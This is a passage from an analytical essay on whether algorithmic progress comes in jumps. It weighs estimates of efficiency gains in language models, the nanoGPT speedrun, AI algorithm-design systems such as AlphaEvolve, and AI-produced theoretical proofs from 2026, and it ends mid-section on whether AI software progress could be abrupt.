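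The shape of the tail is disputed. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, fitted German patents better than a power law. Silverberg and Verspagen agreed that the overall distribution looked lognormal but argued that the extreme tail was heavier. The difference matters for forecasts because a lognormal distribution has a finite average. With enough patents, even the most valuable one becomes a small part of the total, whereas under a power law with exponent 0.7 it remains a substantial part however many patents there are.

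These findings don't carry over directly to algorithms. Patents leave out most of the small improvements that Hanson had in mind, such as a better rule for choosing edges in a simplex program, so they probably make innovation look more concentrated than it is. Measuring gains in money is also different from measuring them on a log scale. If log gains are exponentially distributed, the speedups themselves follow a power law. Financial returns can be even more uneven, because a solver that is only 20 per cent faster than its rivals may win most of the customers.

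## Have machine-learning algorithms improved in jumps?

Merge sort gives the same answer as insertion sort, but faster. A language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, can always predict a little better, and its developers can usually improve its predictions by spending more on training. To measure progress in the algorithms, researchers must therefore separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets, and the results depend heavily on how they do this. In one reconstruction, two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain from 2012 to 2023, measured on a log scale, while in a public contest that began in 2024, the largest step accounts for 11 per cent.

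### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers train a language model on a large amount of text by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. They measure the computation this takes in FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications. They usually judge the model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text outside its training data, so lower is better.

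The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. To reach a lower loss, the old method might need 10²² FLOP and the new one 10²¹, a gain of 10. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, like the advantage of merge sort over insertion sort, which grows with the length of the list.

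### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for 231 models and fitted a formula of this form:

loss = A ÷ (N·p)^α + B ÷ (D·q)^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The multipliers p and q represent better algorithms, and in the formula they grow by a fixed percentage every year. In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000x between two actual models.

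They also estimated that the Transformer, the network design behind almost all language models since its invention in 2017, brought a gain of 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 46x. The 7.2x gain is about 20 per cent of the total log gain and equals less than two years of progress at the average rate. Even a 46x gain would equal less than four years, so the Transformer was not a jump by the ten-year cutoff. But the formula assumes steady growth, which makes it poorly suited to finding jumps, and Ho and colleagues say it cannot reliably measure single innovations.

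The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data to use partly according to how good their algorithms are, so the fit can confuse the effects of the two. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so it could be nine times too high. Taken literally, dividing the rate by nine would shrink 22,000x to about 3x.

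Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the bias could also be in the opposite direction. In simulations where true progress was 45 per cent a year, the method gave estimates of 16.5 per cent when developers with better algorithms tended to use more data, and 93 per cent when they tended to use less.

Other methods are no more conclusive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and produced estimates ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale. In image recognition, the estimate depends heavily on the target accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the computation needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88 per cent halved every 20 days.

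### Testing the components

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took a more direct approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured the difference. Their ablations used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards:

| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
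| AdamW, a training rule that adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of a simpler rule | 1.67x |
| A newer way of encoding word order | 1.44x |
| A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input | 1.17x |
| Different schedules for shrinking the training steps | under 1.05x |

The gains did not multiply as expected. Gundlach and colleagues reverted everything in the table except the training rule, to imitate an early Transformer. The separate results implied that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it performs worse than in the car it was made for. Ablations of SAT solvers can overstate a component's importance for the same reason. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the 1.33x comes from curves fitted to many runs, and a comparison of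 individual runs gives 2.7x.

Improvements this small cannot add up to anything close to 22,000x, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The Transformer's main predecessor, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time and has to compress the earlier words into a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can access all of them directly.

They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. Some loss is unavoidable because language is partly unpredictable, and they put this minimum at 1.9. The loss above this minimum fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is the training compute.

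The small difference between these exponents has a large effect. To match a Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute budget multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The measured gain was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower one. At 2017 compute budgets, it would have been about 77x.

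The early and modern Transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the later design changes seem to give about the same gain at any scale.

The second scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any additional compute to enlarge the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and data should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the 2020 advice multiplied the compute needed by only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴.

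They then put the pieces together for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change since the LSTM | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Most of the last 2.6x comes from a published estimate of 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word.

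The total falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into units, or many small innovations could explain the gap. They treat the 22,000x as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it starting in 2014. Over the full eleven years, an eight-month halving time gives about 93,000x, and the gap would be 28x.

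### How one invention can look like steady progress

If developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers and then invented nothing for six years, the Transformer's advantage would still grow as their compute budgets grew. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this alone makes Transformers appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs. At that rate, a 77x advantage in 2017 would become about 1,400x by 2023. On a graph, this growth would look like a steady series of discoveries.

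Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models shows no progress. If they all use mixture of experts, for example, each is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of its time, and that factor does not grow. The measured rate of progress is therefore 63 per cent a year or zero, depending on the reference algorithm. Both rates are correct, but only the zero rate measures what researchers added after the switch.

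*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates scale dependence with an extreme case, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and doubling A changes nothing. If T is 150 instead, doubling A raises capability from 15,000 to 22,500. A new algorithm might therefore seem useless until someone had enough compute to benefit from it, much as the halving step in the FFT did in 1942.

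The 77x gain available from the Transformer in 2017 is about half of the total log gain to 2023, and most of the rest arrived gradually as budgets grew. Judging whether this was a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals requires the rate of progress before 2017, which nobody knows well. At Ho and colleagues' average of 2.83x a year, 77x equals about four years of progress, but at any rate below 1.54x a year it equals more than ten. Gundlach and colleagues did not measure the earlier rate, but they cite work that found little benefit in many of the LSTM's variants, which makes a slow rate plausible.

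### The long extrapolation

The 352x figure is extrapolated from experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than ten thousand times as much compute. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. That version put the total gain at 6,930x, according to a comment on a post about data progress by Beren Millidge, and the estimate has since halved.

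Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the total gain is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When they changed that gap by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The Transformer and the rebalancing still made up most of the log gain, so the concentration of the gain is a safer conclusion than its size.

The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Transformers tend to do relatively better on longer texts. Earlier findings also conflict on whether a network's design changes the exponent. Larger LSTM runs would help settle this, but few people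 have a reason to pay for them.

### How much of the progress is data?

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. Yet in a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess for recent software progress is about 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, the progress over that period would be a millionfold improvement. Ho suggests that scale dependence explains part of this and better training data probably explains more.

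Millidge had made the argument for data more forcefully. Qwen3, a Chinese model, has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge credits its training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks in the tests. AI companies also pay experts large sums to write questions and worked answers. Gundlach and colleagues' method would miss most of the improvement from such data, because it measures how well a model predicts a fixed collection of web text, and practising exam questions hardly improves those predictions.

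Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains came from. An experiment in September 2026 did almost exactly this, using one published model recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was far larger and filtered by a trained classifier. Each model's score was its average on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

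With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0x gain and better recipes gave 3.7x, so data supplied about two thirds of the combined log gain. However, going from the oldest data and recipe to the newest gave only about 15x in total (1.57x a year), well short of the 44x that multiplying the two gains would give.

This doesn't contradict the finding about the Transformer, because every recipe in the experiment already used one. Both studies found modest gains from later changes to the model. The experiment was small too, so its results may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they probably benefit more from careful filtering. Much of the work on model design went into keeping very large training runs stable, which a small experiment cannot test.

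Whether data improve in jumps is unclear. Filtering web text a little better each year looks like incremental tuning, and the Pile, a newer collection, did worse than the 2019 data on these questions. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can bring a much larger improvement. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. This 33-fold reduction is available only to someone who already has the large model.

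### Many small multipliers and a few large ones

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts the sources of progress into five groups:

| Source | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| The core learning method | The Transformer, then probably less than 10x from 2018 to early 2026 |
| Methods that make long texts practical | Important, but hard to quantify |
| Tuning to particular hardware | Perhaps 20x over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
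| Better data | Important, size unknown |
| New kinds of training and use, such as reasoning | Not really a matter of efficiency |

A 10x gain in the core method over that period is only about 30 per cent a year. Hardware tuning cannot keep producing gains indefinitely, because a program cannot use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a much higher estimate. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei wrote that leading companies regularly find "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and occasionally one of about 10x. He guessed that they combined to give about 4x a year.

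If Amodei's figures are right, even the largest multipliers are not jumps. At 4x a year, a 10x improvement equals about 1.7 years of progress and would account for 24 per cent of seven years' gain on a log scale. It takes nearly eight improvements of 1.2x to produce one year's 4x gain.

At 4x a year, gains would reach about 16,000x over seven years, and would still be in the thousands if the early years were much slower. Byrnes doubts this total and suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity in use from 60 to 40 per cent. If engineers bring it back to 60, they might call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain, although the company has already counted the full capacity of the new chips as extra compute. Amodei knows of unpublished methods, while Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language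 models. But Amodei didn't list the multipliers, so nobody outside can check the total.

The recent shift to reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of working before they answer, comes close to Amodei's largest category. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift was worth about 10x in training compute. That equals a little over two years of progress at Ho and colleagues' earlier rate for language models. The shift is not a pure efficiency gain, because reasoning models cost much more to run.

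Byrnes checked the breakdown against nanochat, a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat reached a slightly higher score for about $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the 600x might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the learning method, 2.5x from tuning and 8x from data. Excluding hardware, data would account for 45 per cent of the gain on a log scale. Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that the breakdown is possible.

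### The nanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun provides a much more detailed record. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. They may change almost anything except the data, and they must publish their code.

The starting program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, 77 successive records had cut this to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31x. The times in the contest's own log, *Modded-NanoGPT*, make it possible to calculate how much each early step contributed:

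| Record | Main change | Speedup | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (October 2024) | Four changes to the network's design | 1.47x | 11% |
| 2 (June 2024) | Better training settings, newer encoding of word order | 1.43x | 10% |
| 12 (November 2024) | New software for relating words to one another | 1.43x | 10% |
| 9 (November 2024) | Extra connections between layers, other changes | 1.32x | 8% |
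| 3 (October 2024) | Muon, a new training rule | 1.26x | 7% |
| The other 71 steps | | 6.3x together | 53% |

The largest of the 76 steps accounts for 11 per cent of the total log gain, and the five largest together account for 47 per cent. If the log gains followed an exponential distribution, those shares would average 6.5 and 24 per cent. The contest's gains are therefore more uneven than that model predicts, but much less uneven than a power law in which one step holds more than half. Several of the big steps also combined separate changes, which *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists for the early records.

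None of these steps comes close to ten years of progress. Record 12 cut the time by 30 per cent, but that equalled only about a month of progress at the contest's earlier rate.

The size of a step was also a poor guide to its importance. Muon is a training rule that changes a matrix of parameters by about the same amount in every direction, whereas ordinary rules tend to change it strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. It was only the fifth-largest step in the table, but METR classed it as a breakthrough because developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Record 12 was a larger step, but it consisted mainly of moving to a library that other people had just released.

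METR used an AI coding tool to help sort all the records by originality. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21x of the 31x gain, or 89 per cent on a log scale. The classification depends on judgement, but this share is so large that a few disputed cases would hardly matter. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere gave 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and ideas invented for the contest 1.6x. Much of the early progress came from applying a backlog of published work, as in the 1998 release of CPLEX.

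The gains became smaller as the backlog shrank. The first 19 steps, up to January 2025, made the program 15 times faster and account for 79 per cent of the total speedup, measured on a log scale. Over the next 14 months, the program became only about 2.1 times faster. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, none of which saved more than an estimated 4 seconds. In January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) added a new way of representing pairs of neighbouring tokens. METR counts it among the deep ideas, but it saved only about 5 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students lowered the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, after dozens of failed experiments.

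The contest's rules exclude some of the largest possible improvements. The starting program was already a Transformer, entrants cannot improve the data, and a method that helps only in large models would appear useless. The contest is therefore good evidence about progress within one design, but it could hardly have produced another change like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

The contest's gains may also shrink at larger scales. In October 2024 the organisers applied the current recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as in the contest. The recipe cut the cost of matching GPT-2 on one test from $576 to $233, a factor of 2.5. By then, the small model's training time had fallen by a factor of about 3.5.

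A second contest, for a model with 350 million parameters, shows how easily a long series of small steps can look like a jump. The starting program took 5.8 hours. The first new record, in January 2025, took 29.3 minutes, almost 12 times faster, and six further records cut that only to 24.5 minutes. The first record accounts for 93 per cent of the total speedup on a log scale, but its author had simply scaled up the recipe from the smaller contest, where the same progress had taken more than a dozen separate steps.

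## Do AI systems that design algorithms find large or small gains?

People found most of the improvements described so far, but AI systems have also been designing algorithms since 2022. In programs that people use, most of their gains have been between 1 and 30 per cent. In theoretical computer science, their results from autumn 2026 include some of the largest advances in the field's history, but these have not yet made working programs faster.

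### How the search works

The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user has to supply inputs including a description of the problem and a starting program, which is typically naive. The user usually also writes an evaluator, a test that runs a program and scores it.

AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. A language model changes some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones join the population from which the model picks its next starting points.

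Suppose the program decides which machine in a data centre gets each job. A job that needs two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory could go to a machine with two processors and 64 gigabytes free. That would leave 56 gigabytes that no other job can use, because the machine has no free processors left. The evaluator can replay a day's jobs and add up this kind of wasted capacity. The language model rewrites the rule for choosing machines, and the system keeps the rules that waste the least.

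Designing the evaluator is often the hard part. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Gains in working programs

AlphaEvolve had two well-known predecessors at DeepMind, AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023). Both learned by playing a kind of game. AlphaTensor's moves built up a method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), while AlphaDev's were individual processor instructions for sorting. DeepMind reported these gains for the three systems:

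| System | Task and baseline | Result | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, against Strassen's method | 47 multiplications instead of 49 | New method |
| AlphaEvolve | 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, against Strassen's method | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | New method |
| AlphaDev | Sorting five items, against a standard C++ library | Up to 70% faster | Better constant |
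| AlphaDev | Sorting more than 250,000 items, against the same library | 1.7% faster | Better constant |
| AlphaTensor | Large matrices on particular chips, against the usual methods | 10–20% faster | Engineering |
| AlphaEvolve | Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, against the existing rule | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Engineering |
| AlphaEvolve | A matrix routine used to train Gemini, against the existing version | 23% faster | Engineering |

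The two matrix results are new methods, but the gains are small. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A program can treat a larger matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks and apply his method again to the blocks. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices this way takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, while AlphaEvolve's method takes 48.

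That saving grows with the size of the matrix, because the method can be applied repeatedly. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be split into 4 × 4 blocks six times, so the method with 49 multiplications needs (49/48)⁶, or about 1.13, times as many multiplications as the one with 48. In theory the number of steps falls from about n^2.81 to n^2.79, but theorists had reached lower exponents by the early 1980s.

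AlphaDev's gain shrinks as the list gets longer because the short routines do only part of the work of a long sort. The faster matrix routine had the same limitation. It cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent, which suggests that the original routine took up roughly 5 per cent of that time and that even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models progress at a rate of 2.83x a year, so a 1 per cent saving equals about three and a half days of progress.

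Other systems have since produced similar results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, which lets AI agents rewrite entire SAT solvers instead of single files. It started with solvers from the 2024 competition, and its best solver beat the top two solvers of 2025 on that year's formulas.

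SATLUTION's gain therefore exceeded a year of human progress on this test. The score was the average running time, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. With 400 formulas and a limit of 5,000 seconds, solving one more formula lowers the average by at least 12.5 seconds, so a solver can win by solving a few more formulas. On the 2024 formulas, SATLUTION improved steadily across versions. The agents changed rules of thumb, settings and code throughout the solver, so the gain comes from both new techniques and engineering.

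Agents that tune model training have also found many small improvements. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy left an agent to work on nanochat for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speedup of 1.12x, or an average of about 0.6 per cent per change. The changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers as the one the agent had tested them on.

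The largest practical gain so far may be the tenfold cut in sieving costs for RSA-260, though part of it came from the GPUs.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems, so it made significant progress on about 9 per cent of them. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took about three hours of computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

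*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. This increase in famous problems solved is a jump by any cutoff used so far.

The 372 results have not yet made programs much faster. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of them, but he expected useful applications once people understood the ideas.

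The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. Judging by their titles, roughly half give new or better algorithms, and about a third prove limits on what algorithms can do.

The proof that L = BPL fits neither group. It concerns programs with very little memory, growing only as the logarithm of the input size. To test whether two points in a network are connected, such a program can start at one and move at random, remembering only where it is and how many steps it has taken. If it hasn't reached the other point after enough steps, the two are almost certainly not connected. Researchers already knew how to do this task without randomness. The new proof shows that random choices are unnecessary for every problem of this kind, but it doesn't make the programs faster.

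### Faster algorithms on paper

Several of the new algorithms greatly improve asymptotic running time. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to some power, which theorists spent decades trying to lower. They reached 2.376 in 1990 and 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That improvement is more than 20 times as large as the one made in the previous 34 years.

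At sizes people use, the gains are much smaller or impossible to obtain:

| Problem | Steps before | Steps in 2026 | Gain at a realistic size, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying n × n matrices | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | 3x for n = 10,000 |
| Multiplying n-bit numbers | n log n | n(log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 2⁻¹⁸² | Less than one part in 10⁵⁴ for a million bits |
| Subset sum with n numbers | 2^(0.5n) | 2^(0.49n) | 2x for n = 100 |

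The 3x gain for matrices is relative to methods that nobody uses. Compared with Strassen's method, which people have implemented, the new exponent would give a gain of about 170x at this size if the constant factors were equal. No one has shown that they are close to equal, and Maier expects no change in practical computing.

The result for ordinary numbers looks absurdly small, but Harvey calls it a huge advance in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). He and Joris van der Hoeven had found the previous best method, which many experts thought could not be improved. The record in 1971 was n log n log log n, and all later improvements together removed only the factor log log n. Any positive ε eventually saves more than that. The new method was a surprise, but it builds directly on Harvey and van der Hoeven's.

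Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The standard method, from 1974, splits the numbers into two halves, lists all 2^(n/2) possible sums for each half, and looks for one sum from each half that together equal the target. The new algorithm lowers the exponent by 2 per cent. It would be about 1,000 times faster with 1,000 numbers, but it would still need about 2⁴⁹⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform.

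An even more extreme case is 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which every clause has at most three literals. The exponential time hypothesis held that, for some fixed c above zero, any algorithm for 3-SAT must take at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model wrote 14 million tokens and found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Ten days later, OpenAI announced its own disproof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

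Stefan Szeider, who had helped run old SAT solvers on new computers, calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility for formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it saves no work on them. That threshold has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large. Ordinary solvers are far faster on real formulas.

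### Proofs that rule out future jumps

Some of the proofs make some future breakthroughs impossible or very unlikely. The most important is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, every point in a network gets one of a fixed number of colours. Each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, an algorithm can easily find one by trying each colour for one point and following the links.

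The problem becomes hard if a few rules have to be broken. With enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies 99 per cent of the rules from those where no colouring satisfies more than 1 per cent. NP-hard means that a polynomial-time method for this problem would also give one for SAT and thousands of other problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible. OpenAI's proof covers any percentages in place of 99 and 1, however close to 100 and 0.

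The Max-Cut problem asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that guarantees, on average, about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. It first gives every point a direction in a high-dimensional space, pushing linked points apart, and then divides the space with a random plane. If two linked points are at an angle of θ degrees, the plane separates them with probability θ/180. The first stage counts that link as (1 − cos θ)/2, and the total of these values over all links is never below the true optimum. At the worst angle, about 134 degrees, the probability is 0.742 and the first stage's value is 0.845, so the probability is 87.8 per cent of that value.

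Before 2026, known results had not ruled out a method that guaranteed up to about 94 per cent. An OpenAI model then proved, without using the Unique Games Conjecture, that guaranteeing any fixed percentage above that of Goemans and Williamson's method is NP-hard.

It did the same for vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points that touches every link. A simple method picks any link that the set does not yet touch, adds both its ends, and repeats. The picked links share no points, so any solution needs at least one point for each of them. The method adds two, so it uses at most twice as many points as necessary. Guaranteeing at most 1.99 times as many is now known to be NP-hard.

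These proofs rule out fast algorithms with a better guarantee for every input, but they still allow large gains of the kind that solvers have made. CPLEX became 29,000 times faster at mixed-integer programming even though the problem is NP-hard. This was possible because its users did not need it to handle the worst cases.

A second kind of limit applies to matrix multiplication. In November OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is 2.25, not 2 as commonly believed. Any method for multiplying two n × n matrices must use at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method, so no method can cut the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000. An older proof had already set the minimum at about 2.5n², or 250 million. The new minimum is only twice as high at this size,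 but the difference grows without bound for larger matrices.

### Does scoring favour small steps?

AI systems that design algorithms are likely to miss some large gains. A new method usually starts out badly implemented, so a search that keeps only the fastest programs may discard it before anyone has tuned it. The evaluator's test cases can also be too small to show a better method's advantage. With the step counts used earlier for sorting, insertion sort is faster than merge sort on lists of up to 43 items. An evaluator that used lists of 40 would reject merge sort, even though it would be about 94 times faster on 10,000 items.

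AlphaEvolve's designers tried to reduce the first problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system balances performance against diversity. One technique keeps the best program in each of many categories, such as programs of different lengths, so that an unusual approach can survive while it is still slow. Another develops separate populations of programs side by side. Neither technique helps if the test cases are too small to show a method's advantage.

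An AI system can also improve a program that searches for algorithms, instead of editing an algorithm directly. AlphaEvolve did this for matrix multiplication. A small edit to the search program can lead it to a completely different multiplication method, but in this case the new method saved only one multiplication out of 49.

The theoretical results are stronger evidence that AI can take large steps, but a score did not guide that work in the same way. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all of its 372 results came from a single agent given a single prompt. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, the kind of result best suited to a search that generates many candidates and tests each one. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared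 with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The choice of problems explains some of the contrast. OpenAI's model worked on famous open questions, where any solution counts as a large advance, while Google used AlphaEvolve on production code that engineers had already tuned for years. Matrix multiplication comes closest to a fair comparison, since both systems worked on it. AlphaEvolve's scored search reached an exponent of about 2.79 in 2025, and OpenAI's model reached 2.25 in 2026 by writing proofs. But OpenAI's model was also much more capable, and it was looking for the best exponent, whereas AlphaEvolve was trying to use fewer multiplications on small matrices, where a computer could check the result.

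## Could AI software progress be abrupt?

AI systems have proved famous conjectures, and they have also cut the time it takes to train a small language model by 11 per cent. Either kind of advance could make AI software improve abruptly. Someone might find one idea that makes training vastly cheaper, or AI systems might find small improvements much faster than people do now.

Software progress could be abrupt even if each improvement is small, as long as the improvements come quickly. If progress of 3x a year consists of improvements of 1.2x each, there are six a year, or one every two months. If the same work went ten times as fast, there would be 60 a year, or one every six days, and the year's gain would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000x. Each improvement would still equal only two months of progress at the old rate, and nobody would call it a jump. Even the whole year's gain might not count as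 one. With measurements only from the start and end of that year, AI Impacts would count ten years of progress at the old rate, subtract the one year that had passed, and get nine, which is below its cutoff.

The history of algorithms is decent evidence about how likely a single huge breakthrough is. It is much weaker evidence about a general speed-up in progress, because merge sort didn't help anyone find better sorting algorithms in the way that AI might help researchers improve AI.

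### The argument from history

The historical case against one huge idea making AI progress abrupt is roughly that algorithms many people care about have mostly improved in small steps, and that even big ideas took years to have their full effect on performance. On this view, steps also get smaller as more people work on a problem, and AI is a similar sort of problem with far more people working on it. In a well-known version of this case, Hanson argues that most value comes from many small advances.

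The premise that progress comes in small steps holds for solvers and for the nanoGPT contest, where the largest step accounted for 11 per cent of the total gain on a log scale. It fails for the Fourier transform and for the roughly one in seven algorithm families that improved fastest. It may also fail for language models, if the Transformer accounted for most of their gain up to 2023.

The premise about slow effects fits the historical cases better. The number field sieve and clause learning both took years to produce their benefits. The FFT is again the exception, since users got their hundredfold speedup as soon as they had the program.

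The claim about crowding is plausible, but it depends on what counts as the field. In a discussion with colleagues, Christiano remarked that heavy investment in "Better Software" doesn't mean nobody can make progress at Go.

### Christiano's 10 per cent

After Christiano's conversations with Yudkowsky appeared online, a reader asked Christiano whether inventions that cut the exponent in an algorithm's running time hadn't made performance jump.

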